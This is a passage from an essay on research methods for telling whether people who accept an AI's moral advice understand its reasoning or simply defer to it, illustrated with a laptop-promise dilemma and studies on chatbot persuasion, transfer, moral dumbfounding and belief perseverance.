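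Practice at explaining can also raise a person's score on the restating check without improving much else. *Practice Less, Explain More* (2026) describes an experiment in which some calculus students explained their reasoning and received feedback from a language model. They later gave better explanations than students without this practice, but were no more accurate at solving ordinary problems. The researchers note that their multiple-choice questions may have been too crude to detect a deeper understanding. Either way, someone who writes essays for a living will probably do better on the restating check than an equally thoughtful person who doesn't.

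It helps to let people answer aloud, ask them follow-up questions, and accept examples in place of general statements. If someone scores low, researchers should try another kind of test instead of concluding that the person is deferring. If an AI interviewed Julie and wrote out her reasons for her to approve, as GPT-4o did for the tutors, she would be agreeing with an AI's account of her own reasons, and the researchers would have to find out whether she understood that account.

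Finally, the person may not have written the explanation. Any current chatbot can produce the third answer in the table in seconds and word it differently for every participant, so polished writing is poor evidence of understanding when people answer at home. It isn't always good evidence of learning in class either. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported being more engaged but did worse on a test than those who studied in traditional ways.

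The best protection against participants using a chatbot is to watch them answer. Eleftheriou and colleagues held their sessions by video call and had participants share their screens throughout, while Hall and colleagues talked to people in person. Live sessions cost more than an online survey and limit how many people can take part, and screen sharing can't reveal a phone on the desk. A spoken follow-up question is harder to pass to a chatbot unnoticed, although someone could still memorize an AI's explanation beforehand.

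## Can new cases show whether people have taken up the reasons?

Someone who can restate a moral argument may still be unable to apply it, so researchers should also test people on a case the AI never discussed. Using what you learned from one case to judge another is called transfer. Judging a similar case correctly is one of the six abilities in Hills's account of moral understanding, and Hills's first reason for valuing that understanding is that it lets people make true judgements in other circumstances.

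### How the check works

The researchers first work out where the AI's argument about the laptop applies. They then write some cases that keep its reason, that someone is relying on your promise, and change almost everything else. In other cases they remove the reason and change little else. The table shows what two people who missed the reason would say. One has memorised "sell to your uncle", and the other follows the slogan "a promise is a promise".

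| New case | What the argument implies | "Sell to your uncle" | "A promise is a promise" |
|---|---|---|---|
| You promised to babysit your niece on Saturday, and a neighbour offers you more money for the same evening | Babysit your niece | No answer, or a guess | Babysit your niece |
| Your uncle tells you to go ahead and take the $300 | You may sell to the stranger | Sell to your uncle | You may sell to the stranger |
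| Your uncle once said he might like the laptop, but you promised nothing | You may sell to the stranger | Sell to your uncle | You may sell to the stranger |
| You find out that your uncle has bought another laptop and forgot to tell you | You may sell to the stranger, perhaps after checking with him | Sell to your uncle | Sell to your uncle |

The babysitting case is a weak test by itself, because anyone who generally favours keeping promises will get it right. The second and third cases are more useful because the verdict should change, and someone who only memorised it won't change it. Only the last case distinguishes people who have taken up the reason from those who have learned the slogan, because the promise still stands but nobody is relying on it any more.

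The argument gives you a reason to sell to your uncle, and removing that reason doesn't prove that you may sell to someone else. Ruth might think you should let your uncle have the laptop even without a promise, because relatives should do each other favours. So researchers need to ask people why they gave each answer. If Ruth mentions favours, she has a second reason. If she still cites the promise when none was made, she hasn't understood the argument. Letting people answer on a slider also helps, because Ruth's view might weaken without reversing.

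As with restating, a good score doesn't show that people got the reason from the AI, since most adults could judge these four cases without its help. One solution is to give two groups the same verdict with different arguments. One group reads that your uncle is relying on you, and the other reads that relatives should come before strangers. Then both groups judge a case in which you promised the laptop to a neighbour, who is relying on it. Only the first argument gives you a reason to keep that promise. If the first group is more likely to say you should keep it, at least some people were using the argument they read.

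### Peter and the subtle cases

In a passage that Hills quotes, the philosopher Karen Jones describes a man who would do badly on this check. Peter is committed to opposing sexism and racism, and he can pick out blatant examples. When someone explains why a subtler case is sexist, he can sometimes see it. But he is bad at working out whether the next subtle case is sexist too.

Peter would pass if researchers tested him only on blatant cases, so some of the new cases have to be ones that people could get wrong. Suppose you told your uncle that you would "probably" sell him your laptop, so he gave his old one away. He is relying on you, but you never quite promised. This case is a better test of whether someone has thought about why reliance matters, but it is also less clear what the argument implies here, and two careful people could reasonably disagree. Researchers could have several people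 work out the answers independently and drop the cases on which they disagree, but they would lose some of the hardest cases.

Peter might do well on the restating check, since he can follow an explanation he is given, but he has trouble applying it to new cases without help. Hills lists these as separate abilities, and people like Peter are a good reason to test both.

Jones defends trusting other people's moral testimony with the case of Peter, who couldn't see why some women considered certain would-be members of a group sexist. Jones thinks Peter should have been willing to take the women's word for it. So someone who fails the new-case check may still be right to hold the verdict.

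### Failing to notice that a reason applies

People can also fail because they don't think to use what they know. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) had people read a story in which a general captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along many roads at once. The participants then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with X-rays. The solution is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions, and people tended to find it if the researchers hinted that the story might help. In later experiments, people rarely made the connection without a hint, even when the experimenter had stated the principle behind the story.

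These readers presumably understood the story. Similarly, someone might see exactly why you should sell to your uncle but not think of that reason when asked about babysitting. It makes sense to ask twice, first without a hint and then with one, such as "Does the reason for selling to your uncle apply here?" If the hint is enough, the person probably understood the reason but hadn't made the connection. If it makes no difference, they more likely didn't understand the reason.

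It also matters how different the new case is from the original. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, distinguish near transfer, between closely related subjects such as algebra and geometry, from far transfer, between loosely related ones such as algebra and Chinese. They describe an analysis that combined 14 meta-analyses, with 21,968 participants, of activities meant to improve general mental ability, including memory exercises, video games and music lessons. The analysis showed near transfer, but far transfer disappeared once they allowed for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results.

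Those programmes trained general abilities, not moral reasoning, so they are only a rough guide. But they suggest that we shouldn't expect Ruth's grasp of the laptop argument to help her decide how a hospital should allocate organs. Doing badly on that question would be no evidence about whether she was deferring on the laptop.

Very similar cases have the opposite problem. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* describes an old theory by Thorndike and Woodworth that transfer depends on how many features two areas share. A new case about an aunt and a tablet shares so much with the original that people could get it right by resemblance alone. The case in which your uncle tells you to take the $300 avoids this because it looks almost identical to the original but has a different verdict, so anyone going by resemblance will get it wrong.

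### What chess has that ethics lacks

The clearest example of using new cases to test what people learned from an AI comes from chess. The program AlphaZero taught itself the game and plays it better than any human. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched its internal workings for ideas that shape its play but seem to be missing from human games. They kept the ideas that an earlier, weaker version of the program could learn from examples, then tried to teach some of them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

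Each grandmaster first tried to solve a set of puzzles, then studied how AlphaZero would have continued from the same positions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Nobody told them what the ideas were. In one puzzle, most players would press on with an attack against the enemy king, but AlphaZero pulls its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board.

All four grandmasters improved. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 51 afterwards, though one only went from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, since it had only four participants. They also acknowledge that the grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves in general, instead of learning the particular ideas. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero moves would have helped settle this.

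The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. This is reasonable in chess, because games end in a win, a loss or a draw, and AlphaZero's results show that its moves are usually better than a human's. Nothing similar shows that a chatbot is usually right about assisted dying. Marking people's moral judgments by whether they matched the chatbot's would only measure agreement with it, so Paul would score very well.

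Researchers should therefore mark people's answers by whether they are consistent with the argument the person accepted. This also suits the purpose of finding out what the endorsement rests on. In *The Object of Moral Understanding*, Dishaw (2024) describes Anna, a journalist who is about to travel to a war zone. If she tells her parents, they will lie awake worrying, and if she doesn't, she will have to lie to them. She thinks it through carefully and decides to lie. Dishaw argues that Anna has partial moral understanding even if this decision is wrong. In that case, if researchers marked her only on whether she was right, she would score lower than someone who reached the right answer by tossing a coin.

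Another of Dishaw's characters, a hedge fund manager, shows a limit of the check. He is thinking of buying the rights to a medicine and raising the price so far that many patients can't afford it. He can explain why this would be wrong and say whether it would still be wrong in a wide range of slightly different scenarios, but he doesn't see its wrongness as a reason not to do it. He would answer correctly if researchers asked him only which acts are wrong, so they should also ask what he thinks he should do.

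### Do changes of mind after talking to an AI carry over?

No published experiment seems to have taken people who accepted an AI's moral verdict and given them new dilemmas, some that the AI's argument covers and some that it doesn't. According to *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisors in the military, most evidence in this area comes from one-off laboratory encounters with a single dilemma. A few recent experiments come closer to this test.

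Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how immoral eight acts were on a 9-point scale. Participants discussed four of the acts with a chatbot for five minutes each. The chatbot had hidden instructions to make people more lenient if their rating was above 5 and stricter if below. For the other four, they chatted about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. The chatbot shifted ratings in both directions. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the ratings it had tried to lower had fallen from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation, and then to 6.8.

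Participants rated the same eight acts each time, so the study shows that the changes lasted but doesn't show whether they carried over to new cases. The data do allow a partial test of this, because three of the acts involve favouritism: a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly, a judge takes a case in which his friend is the defendant, and a player passes the ball only to his close friends. If the chatbot gave someone a good reason to be more lenient about the manager, that reason might well apply to the player. Teng and colleagues could check whether those ratings moved together, although with so few people the answer would be very uncertain.

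In the second experiment by Lyu and colleagues, 274 US adults judged the 20 dilemmas, either alone or after discussing them with the rule-based or the consequence-based chatbot. Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had never mentioned, including mandatory vaccination, legal euthanasia and limits on gun ownership.

The rule-based chatbot made people more inclined to judge by rules, and people who were more inclined to do so supported the policies less. The researchers estimated how much of the chatbot's effect on people's views of each policy came through this change in inclination. They estimated that the change reduced people's willingness to vote for all 11 policies and their agreement with 10 of them. These estimates rely partly on a correlation, and people who judge by rules might dislike new policies for other reasons.

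The chatbot's influence seems to have carried over to the new policies, though probably not because participants were applying its reasons. An argument against harming some people to benefit others bears much more directly on harsh interrogation of terrorists than on limits on gun ownership, yet support fell for both. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people became reluctant to approve anything that might break a moral rule. Since every policy was new, "no" was always the cautious answer. Testing people only on babysitting has the same weakness. To find out whether participants were applying reasons, the researchers would have needed some policies that the chatbot's arguments supported.

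The chatbot that argued from consequences made people think more about consequences but had no significant indirect effect on their views of any policy. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this, because people can agree that outcomes matter and disagree about what the outcomes will be. Two people who both took up the chatbot's reasoning could take opposite sides on mandatory vaccination. Anyone scoring a new-case check has to know what each person believes about the facts, or they will mistake a disagreement about vaccines for a failure to apply the argument.

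A proper new-case check exists for news stories, which have right answers. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) asked 67 people to judge whether headlines with images were real or fake. Participants then discussed each one with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the correct answer, judged it again, and finally judged new stories without help. They did this three times over four weeks.

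The chatbot persuaded people who had started with the wrong answer to change it in 81% of conversations, and accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points. But people's accuracy on new stories was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, did not change significantly over the four weeks. We can't tell whether the chatbot caused the decline, because nobody did the task without it.

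Moral arguments might carry over to new cases better than verdicts on photographs do, because the reason for keeping a promise to your uncle applies to many other promises, while learning that one photograph is fake tells you little about the next. Still, the study shows that people can repeatedly agree with an AI, and be right to, without learning to judge for themselves.

People tended to be better at spotting fake stories without help when the chatbot had asked guiding questions, and worse when it had given the answer away at the start. That would favour the Socratic advisors that Landes and colleagues prefer, but Rani and colleagues looked at many conversational strategies in a small sample, so some of these correlations could be due to chance. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked an AI for help did worse once it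 was no longer available, but weaker solvers may have asked for more help.

### When a reason doesn't carry over

The new-case check assumes that a reason that counts in one case will count in similar ones. Moral particularists, the best known of whom is the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, deny that reasons have to work this way. They hold that the same fact can be a reason for doing something in one situation and no reason, or even a reason against it, in another.

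Suppose your uncle wants the laptop to send threatening messages to his ex-wife, and he is relying on you to sell it to him. You obviously shouldn't sell it. Someone who thinks that reasons are general might say that his reliance still counts in favour of selling but the threats outweigh it, while a particularist can say that his reliance counts for nothing here.

If particularists are right, a person who departs from what the argument implies may have noticed something the researchers missed. Ruth might say that you can skip the babysitting because your niece's parents can easily change their plans, while your uncle has already stopped looking for a laptop. The researchers would mark this as a failure, although it is a more careful judgment than the one they expected.

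Asking people to explain their answers would deal with much of this, but it would be unfair to someone like Julie, who notices differences that she can't describe. Researchers could instead show her two cases side by side and let her point to anything that matters to the verdict. They should also change one feature at a time. If two versions of the laptop case differ only in whether your uncle has released you, a change of verdict can only be a response to that.

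Particularism is a good reason not to fail someone for a single unexpected answer, and to be wary of distant cases, but it is less of a threat to the check as a whole. Particularists too would expect some difference between two cases that deserve different verdicts, because they don't think reasons come and go at random. If someone's answers keep departing from an argument they say they accept, and neither they nor anyone else can find a difference that would explain it, they probably haven't taken up the argument.

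### Predicting what the AI would say

Paul could pass the check without forming a view of his own. If he has used the chatbot for months, he can ask himself what it would say about the babysitting and give that answer. A law clerk can likewise predict a judge's rulings while disagreeing with them.

To do this well, Paul would need to know which features of a case affect the AI's verdict. He would have to realise, for example, that the AI would let you sell to the stranger if your uncle had released you. So if he passes, he has probably grasped the AI's argument, which is much better than memorising a sentence. But he would still accept the verdicts because they are the AI's. The check is good at catching people who haven't followed the argument, but much worse at catching those who have followed it and still defer.

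This problem matters less in chess, if it arises at all, because a grandmaster who has only learned what kind of move AlphaZero tends to play will still play better. Even so, Schut and colleagues asked the grandmasters to describe their thinking. One of them explained what a surprising queen move prevented and which square it protected, so he was clearly doing more than guessing what AlphaZero would play.

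For each new case, researchers could ask people what the AI would say and, separately, what they think themselves. If Ruth predicts that the AI would recommend babysitting but disagrees, she is evidently not just following it. But if her own answers always match her predictions, we learn very little, since she may simply agree with the AI.

Showing people a new verdict that conflicts with the AI's argument would be more revealing. The researchers would write this verdict themselves, present it as the AI's, and tell participants the truth afterwards. Paul has a reason to accept the verdict because he trusts the AI, while Ruth has a reason to reject it.

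The conflict can't be too obvious, or Paul will assume that the AI has made a mistake. In the studies by Landes and colleagues, people turned against advice when its reasons were absurd. The case in which your uncle has already bought another laptop would work well. The AI could say, "You made a promise, so you should still turn down the $300." This sounds sensible enough that someone checking only for glaring faults would probably accept it. Ruth should notice that nobody is relying on the promise any more.

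## Can objections show what an endorsement rests on?

Someone can restate an AI's argument and apply it to new cases, yet accept the verdict only because the AI gave it. To test for this, researchers can ask people to answer an objection and examine their answers, or they can challenge something the belief might rest on and see whether people still hold it.

### Asking people to answer an objection

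On Sliwa's account, someone who understands a verdict can rule out rival explanations of it, and answering an objection often requires this. Suppose a researcher tells people who endorsed keeping the promise that a friend disagrees. The friend says either "Your uncle would understand if you sold to the stranger," which GPT-4o also predicted in the selfish advice it wrote for Landes and colleagues, or "You could give the extra $100 to charity." The researcher then sorts the replies.

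| Reply | "Your uncle would understand" | "You could give the $100 to charity" |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the argument | "Then ask him. If he lets me off, fine, but I can't decide that for him." | "It's him who'd have to find another laptop, so he'd be paying for my donation." |
| Adds a new reason | "He lent me money when I was a student, so I owe him." | "My family would never trust me again." |
| Appeals to the AI | "The AI must have thought of that, and it still said to keep the promise." | "It didn't mention charity. I'd have to ask." |
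| Gives no reason | "A promise is a promise." | "I don't know, it just seems wrong." |

The charity objection is better than the other one at exposing people who have the right verdict for a different reason from the AI's. Someone who thinks selling to the stranger would be wrong because it's greedy can't answer it, since giving the money away isn't greedy.

Giving up the verdict isn't always a failure. If the $100 would buy medicine that a child urgently needed, many thoughtful people would break the promise and apologise to their uncle. So scorers should look at why people give up the verdict. They should also judge whether a reply meets the objection, not whether it would win the friend over. As *Bootstrapping and Persuasive Argumentation* points out, you can successfully answer someone's objection without changing their mind.

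New reasons are harder to interpret. A person who mentions an old loan may have had it in mind all along or may have thought of it on the spot, like the people in the choice blindness experiment who defended views they had never held.

### People who defer often don't say so

Objections would help show what an endorsement rests on if people who relied on the AI said so when challenged. *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* (Mercier, Majima and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people who have deferred admit it, using a task with no moral content. About 600 people in the US and Japan judged which line was longer in each of ten pairs of squiggly lines. After each answer, they saw what one or more earlier participants had supposedly said. The researchers had made up those answers so that their source would seem worth following. In one version, for example, the source was right every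 time.

The tenth pair was misleading, and 78% of the Americans and 87% of the Japanese participants chose the wrong line at first. Most of them then switched to the source's answer, except in one Japanese group. Before learning whether it was right, they wrote an argument to convince the next participant. Americans who had followed a majority were the only group in which more than half of those who switched (57%) mentioned the source. About 24% of the Americans and 11% of the Japanese participants argued from how the lines looked, although the other line had looked longer to them a minute earlier.

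According to Mercier and colleagues, an experiment in Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, had an even clearer result. The experimenters told participants the correct answer to a reasoning problem and asked them to convince someone else. None of the participants mentioned that the experimenters had given them the answer, and they made up bad arguments instead.

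These people were trying to persuade a stranger, not explain why they believed something. They may have left out the source because they thought mentioning it wouldn't be persuasive. They had some reason to think so, because in a second experiment by Mercier and colleagues, people were less likely to switch when someone described the source's record to them than when they had watched the source being right. Paul might be more open about the AI if a researcher asked what his belief was based on. But Mercier and colleagues suspect that people also want credit for their opinions, and that motive is probably stronger for moral questions, where relying on someone else can look bad. So a reply that appeals to the AI is good evidence of deference, but a reply that doesn't mention the AI is only weak evidence against deference.

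### When the reasons run out

Some people won't be able to answer the objection at all. The best-known study of this is Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), *Moral dumbfounding*, which Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) describe in a critical paper called *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*. (This Julie is a character in the story that follows, not Sliwa's.)

The researchers interviewed 31 students at the University of Virginia. One story was about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret, and feel closer afterwards. When students said this was wrong, the interviewer argued back, pointing out that nobody was harmed. At the start 20% of the students thought it was acceptable, and by the end 32% did. Many of the others ran out of reasons and said something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." The researchers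 called this moral dumbfounding, meaning that someone stubbornly maintains a moral judgment while puzzled that they can't support it.

Nobody had given these students a verdict to defer to. Haidt thinks they felt a flash of revulsion and knew intuitively that the act was wrong. Someone who can't answer the charity objection may be in the same position. She may have felt as soon as she heard about the promise that you should keep it, in which case her belief doesn't depend on the AI's argument or its word.

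Royzman and colleagues doubt that the students lacked reasons. They asked 24 other students to rate from 0 to 100 how believable it was that the siblings' relationship wouldn't suffer, and the average rating was 25. In a second study they interviewed 28 students, 21 of whom condemned the siblings. The interviewer told 19 of these that it was "a given" that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of the 19 changed their verdict, but 17 dropped at least one reason they had given, and 13 said they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. Yet at the end, all 21 said they couldn't believe the siblings' actions would have no bad consequences. When the interviewers pointed out the inconsistency, most of the students explained that they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to assume there was no harm.

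A third study, of 53 students, used a stricter test. Only 14 of them believed both that the siblings had done no harm and that harmless acts aren't wrong. Four of the 14 had condemned the siblings. After further interviews, only one student counted as dumbfounded, because he still condemned them and admitted that he couldn't reconcile his answers.

That estimate is probably too low. It leaves out everyone who expected the siblings to come to harm, and Royzman and colleagues accept that some people may expect harm because they already think the act is wrong, in which case their verdict doesn't rest on harm. But the original figure was probably too high, and it came from a small study. Cillian McHugh's doctoral thesis, *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018), notes that direct evidence for moral dumbfounding was limited to that one study. *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*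 (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) proposes that reasons, not feelings, explain it.

The dispute makes little difference to the objection check, because on either account people can fail to answer an objection without deferring to an AI. They may be relying on intuition, as Haidt argues, or they may have reasons that they stopped mentioning because the interviewer had ruled them out, as Royzman and colleagues argue.

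The second study suggests that objections need careful wording. If the researcher says "It's a given that your uncle would understand", Ruth may politely drop a reason she still believes. It is better to present the objection as a friend's opinion and ask Ruth whether she thinks it is true. Asking for people's verdicts before the AI answers, as in the restating check, would also identify those who already had a strong intuition.

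### Taking away one support at a time

The reasons people can give for a verdict may not be what sustains their belief in it. Howell defines deference by what sustains a belief, so the most direct test for it is to remove a possible support and see whether the belief changes.

The researchers start by showing everyone the AI's answer about the laptop. Participants rate their confidence from 0 (certain that you may sell to the stranger) to 100 (certain that you should keep the promise), with 50 meaning undecided. The researchers then randomly divide them into four groups:

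- **Argument refuted.** Participants learn that your uncle never made any plans around the laptop. He offered to buy it only to get it off your hands. The AI hears this too and repeats its verdict, without giving a new reason.
- **Verdict withdrawn.** Nothing changes about your uncle, but the AI says that it no longer thinks you have to keep the promise. It doesn't explain why.
- **Both.** Participants learn the truth about your uncle, and the AI withdraws its verdict.
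- **Neither.** The researchers just ask for the rating again.

The AI has to withhold its reasons. If it explained why it had changed its position, it would be raising an objection to the argument, and Ruth might find the objection convincing. If it defended its verdict with a new argument, she might accept that argument.

Everyone then gives a second rating. The figures in this table are invented and only illustrate the pattern each kind of belief would produce.

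| What the belief rests on | Neither | Argument refuted | Verdict withdrawn | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's word (Paul) | 80 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| The reasons (Ruth) | 80 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| A mixture, where each adds something | 80 | 65 | 65 | 50 |
| A mixture, where either is enough | 80 | 80 | 80 | 50 |
| Neither, such as a fixed conviction that promises bind | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Someone for whom either support is enough looks the same as someone with a fixed conviction until both supports are gone.

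Group averages can still mislead. If half the participants were like Paul and half like Ruth, the average would be 65 when the argument failed and 65 when the AI withdrew its verdict, the same as if everyone had relied partly on the argument and partly on the verdict. Researchers would have to look at the individual ratings, where two clusters, around 50 and 80, would suggest two kinds of people. Researchers could also give each person several dilemmas with a different change in each, though participants might soon notice that the AI kept changing its verdicts.

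Nobody appears to have run this test on AI moral advice. Landes and colleagues damaged the AI's reputation in their second study, but they did so before it gave its advice on the dilemma and didn't retract the advice afterwards.

The test would suit the definition of deference that Landes and colleagues use, because it allows for partial deference. On this definition, people defer when they give someone's word considerable weight as evidence. The definition comes from Worsnip, Lane and colleagues (2025), *Authority or Autonomy?*, a review of philosophical work on when people should defer to experts and psychological work on when they do.

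### When a good judge changes its mind

The most doubtful figure in the table is Ruth's 80 after the AI withdraws its verdict. If the AI is usually right, the withdrawal is evidence that she has missed something, and a sensible person would take that into account.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose the argument alone makes Ruth 80% confident that you should keep the promise, which is odds of 4 to 1. She also thinks that the AI is right nine times out of ten on questions like this, and that its mistakes are independent of hers. If the AI says that you may sell to the stranger, she should divide her odds by 9, which gives 4 to 9, or about 31%. If she thought the AI was right only six times out of ten, she should divide by 1.5, which gives about 73%. So Ruth might understand the argument perfectly and still change sides because she trusts the AI.

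In *Deference to Experts*, Worsnip describes a "strong view" on which people who lack expertise should set aside their own judgment and believe whatever the experts say. Someone who treated the AI this way would match Paul's row in the table. Jennifer Lackey objects that people shouldn't believe an expert who says something obviously absurd, so their own judgment must still count for something. Worsnip thinks the strong view is more plausible when people aren't competent to assess the evidence, as most of us aren't with climate data.

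Almost any adult can think competently about a promise to an uncle, so Ruth has less reason to give way than she would on organ allocation. The test is therefore easier to interpret on simple questions, but those are also the questions where people least need an AI.

When the AI changes sides, it withdraws its support for the verdict and also supports the opposite one, but only the loss of support matters for the test. The researchers could better isolate that loss by revealing that they tossed a coin to decide which side the AI would argue for. This could be true, since GPT-4o will write advice for either option if told to. The AI's advice would then be no evidence for either option, so Paul should fall to 50 and Ruth should stay at 80.

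If Ruth had also been relying on the word of an AI that is right nine times out of ten, her confidence would have started at about 97% (odds of 36 to 1), and the coin toss would have brought it back to 80%. The drop shows how much the AI's word had added to the confidence she got from the argument.

Even this version isn't perfect. Ruth might reasonably worry that an AI assigned to argue one side had left out something important, as a lawyer would, and she might be a little less confident until she had thought it over. She might also wonder whether the AI had invented your uncle's plans. The researchers can deal with the second worry by giving people the facts directly.

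If they want to keep the real change of mind, they could watch what people do next. Ruth would probably ask why the AI had changed its verdict, or recheck the argument for flaws. If she found none, her confidence might recover. Paul might ask too, but he would have less to check the answer against.

### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

The table also depends on people giving up a belief when its support disappears, and they often don't. Psychologists call this belief perseverance. Royzman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) showed people cases suggesting that taking risks makes someone a better firefighter, or a worse one. Telling them afterward that the evidence was worthless had only a "minimal" effect on their judgments about the connection.

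If people behave like this in the laptop test, Ruth may stay near 80 after the argument fails, and Paul may stay near 80 after the coin toss. Both would then seem to have a fixed conviction. Perhaps some of the firefighter participants had thought of their own explanations, for example that a cautious person would hesitate at the door of a burning building. In that case their belief had new support, and it would be wrong to call it groundless. Similarly, after hearing that your uncle doesn't need the laptop, Ruth could decide that keeping your word matters anyway.

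Even a decisive refutation doesn't always change someone's mind. Trouche, Sander and Mercier, in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, gave puzzles such as this one to 42 students in Paris: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each student then read another participant's argument for one of the two answers. When students with the wrong answer read a good argument for the right one, they switched in only 45% of cases. Moral arguments rarely settle a question as clearly, so we should expect many people to keep an AI's verdict after seeing its argument refuted, whether or not they trust the AI.

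In the same experiment, none of the students who had the right answer gave it up after reading an argument for the wrong one. Understanding seems to have protected them against bad objections, at least with puzzles. So researchers could also test people's confidence with a bad objection, such as that promises count only if you write them down. Ruth should change her mind only when the objection is good. Paul may respond the same way to both, because he is waiting to see what the AI says.

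Researchers could estimate how much perseverance to expect by using a belief that can rest only on the AI's word. The AI could tell people which of two obscure bridges is longer, and the researchers could then reveal that it had picked one at random. Any confidence that remained would be perseverance. If people typically kept a third of their confidence about the bridges, it would not be surprising if Paul kept a third of his confidence about the laptop.

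### Asking again weeks later

All of this happens within minutes of reading the AI's answer. To find out what sustains a belief over time, researchers could question people again several weeks later, without the AI, and raise a new objection. For example, the friend might say that the stranger needs the laptop for university. Paul would have no answer from the AI to repeat, but Ruth could work one out from what she knows about your uncle.

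Lyu and colleagues came closest to such a test when they had participants judge dilemmas again two weeks after discussing them with a chatbot. The chatbots' influence had weakened by then, especially on judging by rules. The rule-based and consequence-based groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how strongly they judged by rules straight after the discussions, and by 0.53 two weeks later. For judging by consequences, the difference fell from 0.98 to 0.73.

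Since the dilemmas were the same each time, we can't tell from the result what sustained the change. Landes and colleagues also mention research by Costello and others in which short conversations with ChatGPT reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20%, with no significant change two months later. People might keep a conclusion that long because they understood the case for it or because they trusted whoever told them.

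A delayed test would be more informative if the researchers also removed the supports at that point. They could refute the argument or reveal the coin toss on the first day for some participants and after three weeks for others. Suppose that revealing the coin toss makes people like Paul much less confident on the first day but has no effect after three weeks, and that refuting the argument has no effect at either time. These people have probably forgotten that the verdict came from the AI and now believe it because they remember believing it. Howell would still call this deference, but to their past selves.

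## What would passing the checks show about the AI's judgment?

The three checks test the person who agrees with the AI, but a hospital thinking of letting an AI advise its ethics committee will want to know about the AI's judgment. If people endorse its verdicts and can explain, apply and defend them, the hospital might take this as a sign that the verdicts are right. How good a sign it is depends on who passes the checks and why.

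### Putting the checks together

Each check lets some deferrers through and fails some people who understand, so it makes sense to use all three in one study. The researchers would pick a set of dilemmas, including some on which almost everyone agrees about the answer. The AI would write an argument for each option, and a coin toss would decide which one a participant reads, so people would sometimes read a case for the wrong option. The study would then go like this:

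1. Participants judge each dilemma on a slider and give their reasons before they see anything from the AI.
2. They read the AI's verdict alone, such as "Keep the promise," and judge again.
3. They read the AI's argument and judge a third time.
4. Those who endorse the verdict restate the argument, judge new cases, and answer one good objection and one bad one.
5. The researchers tell half of them about the coin toss and ask everyone for another rating.
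6. Several weeks later, everyone judges the dilemmas again without the AI, along with some new cases and a new objection.

A comparison group spends the same time on the same dilemmas without any AI, then takes the same checks. Their results show how well people can explain and defend a verdict on their own, and how often they change their minds just from judging a dilemma several times.

If the bare verdict has already convinced someone, reading the argument can't move them much further, so a random half of the participants should skip the second step.

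Tamura and colleagues also prepared an AI argument against each answer, but they told participants so in advance and added that the AI had not determined that their judgment was wrong. This was honest, but it would leave Paul with nothing to defer to, so researchers studying deference have to wait until afterward to explain this. About a third of the participants changed sides anyway. They knew the AI would have argued against either answer, so its opinion probably wasn't what changed their minds.

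No published study appears to have taken all these steps with an AI's moral verdicts. Lyu and colleagues came closest. Their first experiment recorded participants' judgments beforehand and retested them after a delay, but had no comparison group without a chatbot. Their second had that comparison group, but no judgments beforehand and no delayed retest. They didn't ask participants in either experiment to explain a verdict or answer an objection. The first experiment also lost 34 of its 160 participants because they missed at least one session. A longer study would probably lose more, and the people who stayed might be unusually patient.

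### What one endorsement is worth

An invented example illustrates how much the checks could help. Suppose 100 people hear an AI's verdicts. Sixty defer and accept 80% of verdicts, right or wrong. The other 40 weigh the argument and accept 70% of right verdicts and 30% of wrong ones.

When a verdict is right, 76 people endorse it (48 deferrers and 28 weighers). When it is wrong, 60 do (48 deferrers and 12 weighers). A randomly chosen listener is therefore 76/60, or about 1.27, times as likely to endorse a right verdict as a wrong one. If you initially thought the verdict was equally likely to be right or wrong, learning that this person endorses it should make you about 56% confident that it is right.

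Now suppose that the checks pass 80% of the weighers who endorse a verdict and 20% of the deferrers who do.

| Whose endorsement you learn of | Endorsers if the verdict is right | Endorsers if it is wrong | Ratio | Your confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A deferrer | 48 | 48 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Any listener | 76 | 60 | 1.27 | 56% |
| A listener who passes the checks | 32 | 19.2 | 1.67 | 62.5% |
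| A listener who fails the checks | 44 | 40.8 | 1.08 | 52% |
| A weigher | 28 | 12 | 2.33 | 70% |

The checks make an endorsement more informative, mostly by excluding people whose agreement means very little. They can't take you past 70%, because even a perfect check would leave you with the weighers, who accept some wrong verdicts. If the question were so hard that weighers accepted right and wrong verdicts equally often, passing the checks would be no evidence that the AI's verdict was right.

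The result also depends on how many deferrers pass the checks. A deferrer who has used a chatbot for months might predict its answers to new cases well. If half the deferrers who endorse the verdict passed instead of a fifth, a pass would raise your confidence only to 58%.

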